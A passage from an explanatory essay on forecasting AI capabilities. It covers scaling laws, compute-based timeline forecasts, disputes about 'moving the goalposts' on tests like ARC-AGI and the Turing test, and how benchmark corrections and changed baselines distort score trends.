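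Developers benefit most from these methods, because they can train a series of small models with the recipe they plan to use for a large one. Outsiders usually see only the finished products, which differ in data and training as well as compute, so they can seldom use the most accurate methods on the systems they most want to forecast.

### From compute to a date

To predict when an ability will arrive, a forecaster would need more than a perfect law linking compute to ability. They would also have to predict how much developers will spend, how much computation a dollar will buy, and how quickly better algorithms will reduce the computation needed. Researchers often combine these factors into effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some starting date.

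The best-known forecast of this type is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, which estimated when AI would match human abilities in general. Cotra made several guesses about how much training compute such a system would need. Some were based on the computing power of the human brain, and one on all the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. GPT-3, the leading model at the time, had used about 10²³ FLOP. She weighted the guesses and calculated how long effective compute would take to grow to the required level. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

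Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast with what followed, using an analysis by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. She was close on companies' willingness to spend and on the falling price of computation, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer, which added to the growth in compute. Her largest error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. As a result, she expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7 according to the later data.

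The table shows the errors separately, assuming constant growth and a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the scale Astral Codex Ten mentions. Cotra's model was more complicated and gave later dates, but the comparison shows which error mattered most. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 gives the growth in actual compute that her inputs imply.

| Inputs | Growth in actual compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Years to close the gap |
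|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed in 2020 | 2.8 times | 1.3 times | 22 |
| Correcting only actual compute | 3.6 times | 1.3 times | 18 |
| Correcting only efficiency | 2.8 times | 3.0 times | 13 |
| Correcting both | 3.6 times | 3.0 times | 12 |

Cotra's forecast is more sensitive to errors in growth rates than to errors in its biological guesses, which look strange and drew most of the criticism in 2020. If the required compute is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by only about two years at the growth Cotra assumed. An error in a growth rate compounds every year, and the error in efficiency alone moved the date by nine years.

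Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for general AI because researchers could not yet work on it directly, as they had on a fixed image test. The argument was reasonable, but she should have assumed faster progress instead. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the large savings, while the hardest tasks left more room for improvement.

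When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. This shows that the inputs known to be wrong all pushed the date in the same direction. It does not prove that Cotra's date was too late, since no such system exists yet and 2030 is itself a forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the debate, her model gave a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as the present median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model as too confident because it used single values instead of ranges for important inputs.

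A wide range is still appropriate for algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimated it by relating a model's overall score S, on the scale that combines many benchmarks, to its training compute F:

S = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Epoch AI estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

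But the three generations gave quite different slopes, and because k is in an exponent, the estimates range from 1-fold to 50-fold a year. With actual compute growing 3.6-fold a year, Cotra's gap would close in 9 years at the central estimate, 22 years at the low end and 5 years at the high end. The method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models, which Epoch AI did not have enough data to check.

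These growth rates also suggest how many years ahead the small-model methods can forecast. At 3.6 times a year, actual compute takes about three and a half years to grow by a factor of 100. Developers will almost certainly have changed their recipes by then, so the law can stop being useful before compute reaches the end of the range it covers.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The laws of Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A model can improve greatly at mathematics this way without becoming better at predicting ordinary text, so its pre-training compute and loss are less useful for predicting what it can do.

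Reinforcement learning is also harder to forecast from early results. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 public training runs and tested how well forecasting programs and language models could predict each one from its first fifth. Their skill score compares a forecast's error with the error from repeating the last observed value, so a no-change forecast scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. On the smooth loss curves of pre-training and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.62. On the reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting program in the main comparison scored 0.13.

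About a third of the strongest language model's advantage on reward curves came from reading the experiment's description and code. Knowing what the developer is trying to do therefore helps in forecasting reinforcement learning, and the curve alone is a weak guide. No method reliably identified runs that would later fail. Large developers have better records and more experience than these public projects, so their forecasts may be better.

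The older scaling laws become even less reliable when models can use more computation to answer. A model can do better without extra training by writing a long chain of reasoning before it answers or by making many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect of more attempts on GSM8K, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. With one attempt, their fitted curve for the negative logarithm of the pass rate had a floor of about 2, which would limit the pass rate to about 13.5% (e⁻²) however much compute a developer used for pre-training. With about a hundred attempts, the floor disappeared and scores improved faster with training compute.

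The 13.5% ceiling of the Pythia curve is a limit of one recipe, and treating it as a ceiling for all language models would have been badly wrong. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K with prompts that led it to reason step by step, though its training data had included part of the benchmark's practice material. Because limits can depend on the recipe, a forecast based on training compute should also state how much computation the model may use when it answers.

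### Had scaling hit a wall?

In late 2024 several commentators claimed that scaling had "hit a wall". Some meant that AI progress was about to stop, and others meant that larger pre-training runs no longer brought enough improvement to justify their cost. Scaling laws had predicted diminishing returns from the start, so diminishing returns alone would not support either claim. Under a power law, as the loss nears its floor, each equal reduction requires a larger multiple of compute than the last.

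The claim about overall progress was wrong. Epoch AI found that a straight line through leading models' scores as of the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated scores over the following year. Epoch AI chose that date because reasoning models were about to appear, which made it a hard test for the trend and an even harder one for a forecast that progress would halt. Time horizons and scores on difficult tests kept rising quickly through 2025 and 2026.

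The claim about pre-training is harder to judge, because every model that advanced the frontier on Epoch AI's scale after that autumn was a reasoning model, and the success of those models doesn't prove that scaling up pre-training alone would have continued to work. The best single comparison is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after scaling up pre-training without training the model to reason at length. It scored 2.09, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o, released nine months earlier. At the frontier's average growth rate over the whole period, 0.55 a year, the gain in nine months would have been about 0.41, so the actual gain of 0.32 was somewhat below trend but well above zero.

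But by then o1-mini, a small reasoning model from the previous September, had scored 2.16. More pre-training still improved models, but teaching them to reason had become a better way to improve them. Commentators were right that pre-training was losing its lead, but any who concluded that progress would slow were wrong, because developers could put their money and computing power into other methods.

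## What counts as moving the goalposts

Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success after a system has met, or nearly met, the earlier standard. The claim that scaling had "hit a wall" had a broad meaning and a narrow one, and critics use the term for falling back on the narrow one when progress continues. Nobody can score a forecast if the forecaster can redefine the outcome.

Someone is moving the goalposts if they said that passing a test would show a certain ability but, after a system passed or came close, they deny that the system has it and name a different test, with no better reason than that result.

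Most changes to tests don't count as moving the goalposts. Once models saturated MMLU, researchers moved on to harder tests, and nobody had to take back what they had said about MMLU. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argues that even a test that models saturate on the day of its release is useful, because it shows how far they have come. Correcting a faulty test doesn't move the goalposts either, as when Epoch AI fixed errors in its mathematics benchmark. Nor does releasing a harder test in a series whose designers announced in advance that it would get harder. But a person who uses a new test to withdraw a claim about the old one is moving the goalposts, even if the new test is better.

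### The AI effect

The AI effect is the complaint that people stop calling something intelligence once a machine can do it. The best-known version comes from Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field. The technology blog Daring Fireball (2016) quotes her as saying that every time somebody made a computer do something, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" said "That's not thinking".

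In his *CV*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler dates his version of the saying to about 1970 and notes that people usually misquote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". He actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation describes how people stop calling a technology AI once it works. They came to treat speech recognition as ordinary software once it worked well, for example, but nobody withdrew a standard by doing so. Tesler's wording refers to people who define humanity partly by its intelligence and conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence, which means that no machine could ever count as intelligent.

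Chess is the classic case. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter had already changed his standard by then, but he also admitted that his earlier one had been wrong. He told the New York Times in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

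Many people then pointed to Go, which has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's kind of search. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned from games how to evaluate positions, so critics could no longer attribute the win to brute force alone, but they could still say that it only played Go.

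### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, stresses his prediction about language, that by then the public would have no qualms about saying that computers think.

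Language models have met the numerical standard. *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the results of an experiment in which interrogators had to tell a person from a program. When the models were instructed to play a humanlike character, interrogators were right 27% of the time about GPT-4.5 and 44% of the time about LLaMa-3.1. GPT-4o, which served as a baseline, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, failed because interrogators were right about them 79% and 77% of the time.

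GPT-4.5's score of 73% is odd, because a perfect imitation would score 50%. It matched the interrogators' idea of a person better than the real people did, which suggests that the test measures how well a participant matches that idea at least as much as it measures any capacity for thought.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to expose the model. They wrote down their criterion for passing beforehand. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, so the model passed. With so few games, the judges' true success rate when they reached a verdict could be anywhere from about a third to about two-thirds, so Finns may still have some ability to detect the model.

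*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 trials with 37 AI agents on six tasks, including conversation, captioning pictures and estimating colours. A shrinking gap between AI and humans is more useful to a forecaster than a pass on a test, because the forecaster can follow the gap over time without anyone having to agree on what counts as passing.

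Turing's prediction about language has done less well. McCorduck considers it settled that machines can think ("Of course") and regards the definition of thinking as social rather than scientific. Many people still disagree with her. The forum post's writer also wanted a model to pass under other conditions before anyone said it had passed the test. That would move the goalposts for someone who had accepted Turing's five minutes of questioning, but not for everyone. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil bet on whether a computer would pass by 2029, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. Someone who has insisted on those rules since then has not moved the goalposts.

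### The retreat argument and the poor-test argument

People who accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts usually have something like this in mind, which can be called the retreat argument:

1. A sceptic says that no machine could pass a certain test without a certain ability.
2. A machine passes the test.
3. The sceptic still denies that the machine has the ability, and names a harder test.
4. The same thing happens with the harder test, and with the one after that.
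5. A position that survives every possible result can't be wrong, so it says nothing about what machines will do.

The argument often fails because it treats many sceptics as one person. Among the critics McCorduck described, those who thought chess required intelligence may not be the people who later said the same of Go. Step 5 also doesn't follow from step 4, since someone who has abandoned three tests may still accept the result of the fourth. But if machines have passed three "impossible" tests, that is good evidence that they will pass the fourth, whether or not any of the tests showed what people hoped.

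The sceptics' reply is the poor-test argument:

1. People chose a test because they believed that only a system with a certain ability could pass it.
2. A system passes the test.
3. The system fails at other things that anyone with the ability could do.
4. So a system can pass the test without the ability, and the test is a poor measure of it.
5. Researchers should replace poor measures with better ones.

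The argument depends almost entirely on its third premise. That premise was plainly true of Deep Blue, but it is harder to establish for a language model that passes the Turing test and can also write software and solve mathematics problems. The argument is circular if the only reason to deny that the system has the ability is that it is a machine.

Some critics don't use tests at all. *No Ghost in the Machine*, in The American Scholar, holds that a computer only does what people know how to order it to do, so its feats show progress in algorithms and never thought. This position can't move the goalposts because it has no test to change. It is consistent, but forecasters can't use it, since it fits every level of performance equally well.

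### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests are a good example for both arguments because their designers said a good deal in advance. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019, and he and Mike Knoop later founded ARC Prize, which now runs the series. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes these versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", roughly reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

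| Version | What the solver must do | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | nearly 76%, or over 85% with more computation (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with puzzles chosen to be hard for reasoning models | 1% (o1-pro) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026, as Google reported) |
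| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The three climbs took about five years, eleven months and less than six months, so anyone who expected a new version to last as long as the previous one was wrong each time.

The poor-test argument is strong for ARC-AGI-1. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* recounts that when Chollet announced o3's scores, he also said the test was becoming saturated. Other programs were reaching 81% on hidden puzzles, some of them by brute force. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a model with only 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data for about four hours on one chip, solved about 76% of the public puzzles. The model can't do anything else, yet its score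 is close to o3's lower one. It solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, so the new version fixed much of the problem. This is the company's own result, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) accepts records only on hidden puzzles, which programs are less likely to have seen in training.

ARC Prize did less well on timing. On 8 January 2025, a few weeks after o3's result, ARC Prize (2025) announced that future versions would focus on shrinking the gap between people and AI "towards zero". This shows that the designers planned to go beyond version 2 before any system had solved it, but not that they had always meant to replace version 1.

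At the launch of version 3, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize says it also made clear then that saturating the test would not prove AGI. When Astra's scores came in, ARC Prize called them "meaningful progress towards generalization" in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but declined to call the model AGI. This matches what the foundation had said in March, though a critic may find it stingy.

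The human standard depends on how it is defined. ARC Prize (2026) launched version 3 with the claim that humans score 100%, meaning that people can solve every game. OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% is far below the first figure but above the second, though its score comes from hidden games, not the public ones. Version 2 has a similar gap, since at least two people solved each puzzle but eWeek gives the panel's average as 60%.

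### Astra's two scores

The score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions a system needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level as

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A system that needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1%. A system could therefore score 62.7% by solving everything with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing perfectly on some levels and failing the rest.

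ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same simple interface and lets it keep notes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the conversation when it gets too long. Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

The rule against custom harnesses was in place at the March launch, and ARC Prize had a good reason for it. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the high score largely reflected the skill of whoever wrote the harness. But this reason doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains no knowledge of the games and uses features open to any developer.

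OpenAI had objected to the standard harness before Astra came out. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the record grew too long. Changing both raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in the complaint and made it after a poor result, but it also demonstrated the fault. Astra's results also suggest that the harness was at fault. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning switched off and only 17.5% at the lowest reasoning setting, perhaps because it then did some of its thinking in private reasoning, which the harness discarded.

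The right score depends on the comparison. Models should be compared with each other under the same conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with Sol's 7.8% is therefore 62.7%, not the widely shared 99.9%. For comparing a model with people, the adapter is probably fairer, since the human testers remembered their thinking from the previous move. ARC Prize partly disagrees because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. It now publishes both scores. A forecaster who asked in March whether any model would pass 90% by October could not have settled the question unless it specified a harness.

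### Asking for more than 50%

Sceptics can also dispute the success rate used in METR's time horizons. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of about 16 hours requires only 50% success, and that requiring 80% or 95% would leave plenty of room for improvement.

The table applies the horizon formula to this demand, using the earlier illustrative slope of 0.7 and a doubling time of 131 days.

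| Required success rate | Longest task for a model with a 16-hour horizon | Delay until the horizon at this rate is also 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | none |
| 80% | 4 hours | 8 or 9 months |
| 95% | 52 minutes | 18 months |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 28 months |

If the slope and the doubling time hold, a stricter standard delays the forecast but leaves the growth rate unchanged. The delay could be longer, since Claude Opus 4.5's measured 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, a difference of 3.4 doublings or about 15 months. The figures for 95% and 99% are also less reliable, because a few badly written tasks can keep any model from reaching those success rates.

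Asking for an 80% success rate is not moving the goalposts, since METR has published 80% horizons alongside the 50% ones from the start. The case for asking for 95% depends on the use. As one reader of Marcus's essay wrote, a 50% success rate can be very valuable to a researcher who checks every result, but disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to customers. It is sensible to choose a rate that suits the job, but someone who accepted 50% when horizons were an hour long and now asks for 95% should explain why their standard changed.

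### When optimists move them

Optimists can move the goalposts too, by lowering the standard for AGI. In March 2026, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Semafor noted that month that Nvidia's chief executive and the physicist who invented the term AGI had both recently said that AGI was already here. Either man lowered his standard only if he had previously required more.

OpenAI is easier to judge because its 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to The Next Web, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on Astra's score of 99.9% on puzzle games. No score on puzzle games could meet the charter's definition, and The Next Web also reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' benchmark of economically weighted tasks. Knoop responded that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

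A company can also choose the test conditions after seeing the results. OpenAI's draft post, sent to journalists, listed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, and the published post listed it as 99.99%. ARC Prize's table shows 98.6% for Astra's highest reasoning setting with the adapter and 99.9% for a lower one, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the best of several runs. The change hardly matters this close to 100%, but picking the best run could add many points on a noisier test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call re-running tests until the number improves "benchmaxxing".

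Changing or dropping a forecast's date can also move the goalposts. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. People who cite Deep Blue to show that the early optimists were right about chess have dropped the date, which was the part of the forecast that could fail. Revising a date in light of new evidence is fine as long as the forecaster still counts the old one as a miss.

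### Judging an accusation

A useful check is whether the speaker stated the standard before the result. The Finnish researchers did, so they had to report a pass they had not expected. For a benchmark forecast, the standard has to include the harness, the version of the test and the human baseline. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, for example, The Decoder gave the human baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize instead compared Astra's actions with those of the median player who finished each level, which is easier to beat. On that comparison, Astra, using the adapter, needed fewer actions on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that it had effectively reached human parity.

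A change to the standard should fix a fault that someone can demonstrate without mentioning who passed. Cognizant's tiny model and OpenAI's experiment with the two settings each demonstrate such a fault, but the objection "It's only a machine" does not.

The best way to tell whether someone is moving the goalposts is to ask what result they would accept. ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even in games it solved, and acknowledged in September that Astra had proved this wrong. Marcus also made a specific prediction, that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a test of how many online jobs an AI system can complete. His prediction would be even more useful if he had said what he would conclude from a score of 40%. People who say AGI has arrived should likewise be ready to name a score that would change their minds.

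## Forecasting when the benchmark changes

The people who run benchmarks correct faulty questions, add tasks, upgrade the harness or abandon a test, usually for good reasons. Any of these changes can shift the scores suddenly or change the slope of their trend. A forecaster who mistakes this for progress or a slowdown will extend a trend that the models did not follow.

### Why new tests climb and old ones flatten

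Researchers write new tests around tasks that current systems fail. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) identifies four features of the classic reasoning test. The questions are text-only, the answers are easy to grade, experts can solve it within hours, and experts do better than models. Models have saturated so many of these tests that Epoch AI advises designers to give up at least one of the four features. In one trial, its staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%. This result is useful, but it is weak evidence about AI in general because it comes from a deliberate search for weak spots.

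Filtering out questions that models answer correctly also lowers the first scores, as it did on Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of 1,000 candidate questions correctly on any attempt. If the designers test it once and discard the questions it gets right, they will keep about 800, and its score on those will be 0%. If they test it again on the same 800, it will score about 20%.

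Two tests of software repair show how different the slopes can be. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, or one point a month. On SWE-bench Pro, its harder successor, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about seven points a month. The logit scale narrows this difference only a little, to slopes of 0.06 and 0.32 a month. Someone who followed only one of the tests would have thought that progress in programming had nearly stopped or that it was very fast, depending on which test they chose.

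Joining the two tests' scores by eye makes the problem worse. A chart of "the leading coding test" would show scores dropping sharply on the day of the switch. If the forecaster hides the drop by adding the new test's gains to the old test's last score, the result is an impossible score of 138%.

### FrontierMath's corrected problems

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original problems in advanced mathematics, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

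In Tier 4 the faulty share was 19 problems out of 50, or 38%. Suppose that a right answer could never score on those 19. A model able to solve half of all sound problems would then have scored 31% on the old version and about 50% on the new one. With e for the faulty share,

old score = (1 − e) × new score

The errors would have shrunk every gain by the same proportion, so the old trend would have understated both the scores and how fast they were rising. The real effect was probably smaller, because some faulty problems may still have given credit for right answers. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The old version was therefore still usable for comparing models, but not for predicting when one would pass a given score. On the assumption above, no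 model could have scored higher than 62% on the old Tier 4. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the new Tier 4.

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records smaller changes that Epoch AI had made before that. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because more and more models were running out, and it reran only a selection of recent strong models. In January 2026, it fixed two Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro got credit for both, worth up to four percentage points on the 48 private problems. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six, so its score is 17% if a problem counts as solved when either run succeeded.

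### SWE-bench, withdrawn twice

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from public software projects, and a model solves one if its repair passes a set of hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests require a function name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair fails if it uses another name.

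Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible and the rest were solvable, the highest possible score was about 84%, and the best score of 80.9% was already close to it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier error-rate estimate of 5–10%. A forecaster who used that estimate would have put the highest possible score at 90% or more and interpreted the flattening scores as a slowdown in AI.

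Models could also exceed the ceiling because they had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems (6% of the benchmark) that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled the software's release notes, which mention a parameter that the hidden tests require but the problem description leaves out. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem text for at least some problems. The last few points of the trend therefore reflected memorization as well as skill.

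In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, environments and token limits for its own runs of the test, and scores rose significantly. It re-evaluated key models and now leaves all earlier results out of its default chart. Anyone who had joined the old points to the new ones would have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for a leap in ability.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it too and retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while experienced software engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

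If every broken task were impossible, the best possible score would be about 70%, yet the best model had reached 80.3%. Even if it solved every sound task, it must have gained between 8 and 14 points from broken ones. Some tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes, and the engineers identified this as the most common fault, affecting 9.4% of the benchmark. Other points may have come from lucky guesses about what the hidden tests required. Because the faults can raise scores as well as lower them, a forecaster can't correct the series just by lowering the maximum score. But it is hard to attribute most of the rise to these faults. If models had gone from failing every broken task to passing every one, that would explain at most 34 of the 57 points.

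OpenAI sells models that compete on these tests, so it is not a neutral judge of them. Still, it published examples that anyone can check, and its second audit went against its own advice.

### METR's larger set of tasks

METR's two estimates of the doubling time since 2024, 109 days and 89 days, differ mainly because METR changed its tasks in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR badly needed more tasks because the original data, according to *How to game the METR plot*, had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the frontier was in 2025.

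The new tasks lowered the measured horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones, which made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. These two models came out about 750 days apart. On the old tasks, Claude's horizon is 34 times GPT-4's, or 5.1 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 147 days. On the new tasks it is 89 times GPT-4's, or 6.5 doublings, which gives 116 days.

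Switching to the new tasks nearly doubles the one-year forecast. On the old tasks, the horizon starts at 289 minutes, doubles every 109 days and reaches 49 hours after a year, compared with 93 hours on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. So part of the apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks, and forecasters can't say which set gives the true rate until they decide what kind of work the horizon is meant to describe.

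When METR changed its tasks, it also moved to new testing software. It helpfully ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. For Opus 4.5, the new software alone lowered the horizon from 289 minutes to 270, and the new tasks then raised it to 320.

The March 2026 correction worked in the opposite direction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting program had penalised steep curves, so every model's curve came out slightly too shallow. That tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, which exaggerated growth. If the correction cut Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time in the example above would rise from 116 days to 122, about a fifth of the effect of changing the tasks.

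The same analysis shows how much a horizon estimate near the limit depends on details that forecasters are unlikely to consider. If Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve could then have been steeper. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers the original estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning problems on which the model did far better than its predecessor. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of these problems.

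METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged task set nearly saturated a month after its introduction. The measurements that Kinniment and colleagues published in November use yet another set of tasks, so to connect them to the earlier trend line, a forecaster needs models that METR has measured on both sets.

### A human baseline from 2024

A benchmark's questions can stay sound while the human result that gives the scores their meaning goes out of date. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well language models predict events and compares them with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. It uses the Brier score, the average of

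(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation had them matching the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

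The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions. Bastani and colleagues therefore adjust each score for question difficulty and link the superforecasters' score to GPT-4.5's through models that came in between. They acknowledge that the comparison is fully extrapolated. An error of 0.01 in the link would move the estimated date of parity by more than seven months.

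In 2026 the institute announced that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from the firm that sells superforecasters' work, objects that the models keep improving while the human baseline was measured at a single point in time. The forecasters in that baseline also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that developers now know the question types and data sources, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024. It also recalls an earlier claim of parity. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list, but by mid-April, after more questions had been settled, only one did.

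Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its main point is right if the question is whether AI can replace a team of superforecasters today. A fixed baseline is better for tracking model progress. If the human result changed every year, nobody could tell whether a narrowing gap meant better models or a weaker group of people. A forecaster can use the 2024 baseline to predict when models will reach that level, as long as they don't extend the answer to superforecasters in general. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in the autumn of 2026, which would test the link directly if current models answer the same questions.

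The information models are given matters here as much as the baseline. ForecastBench takes half of its questions from prediction markets and similar sites, and on one of its lists the models see the current market forecast. GPT-4.5 mostly copied it, with a correlation of 0.994. Scores on the market questions improved by 0.015 a year on that list, and by more than twice as much, 0.036 a year, on the list where models don't see the forecast.

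### Putting different tests on one scale

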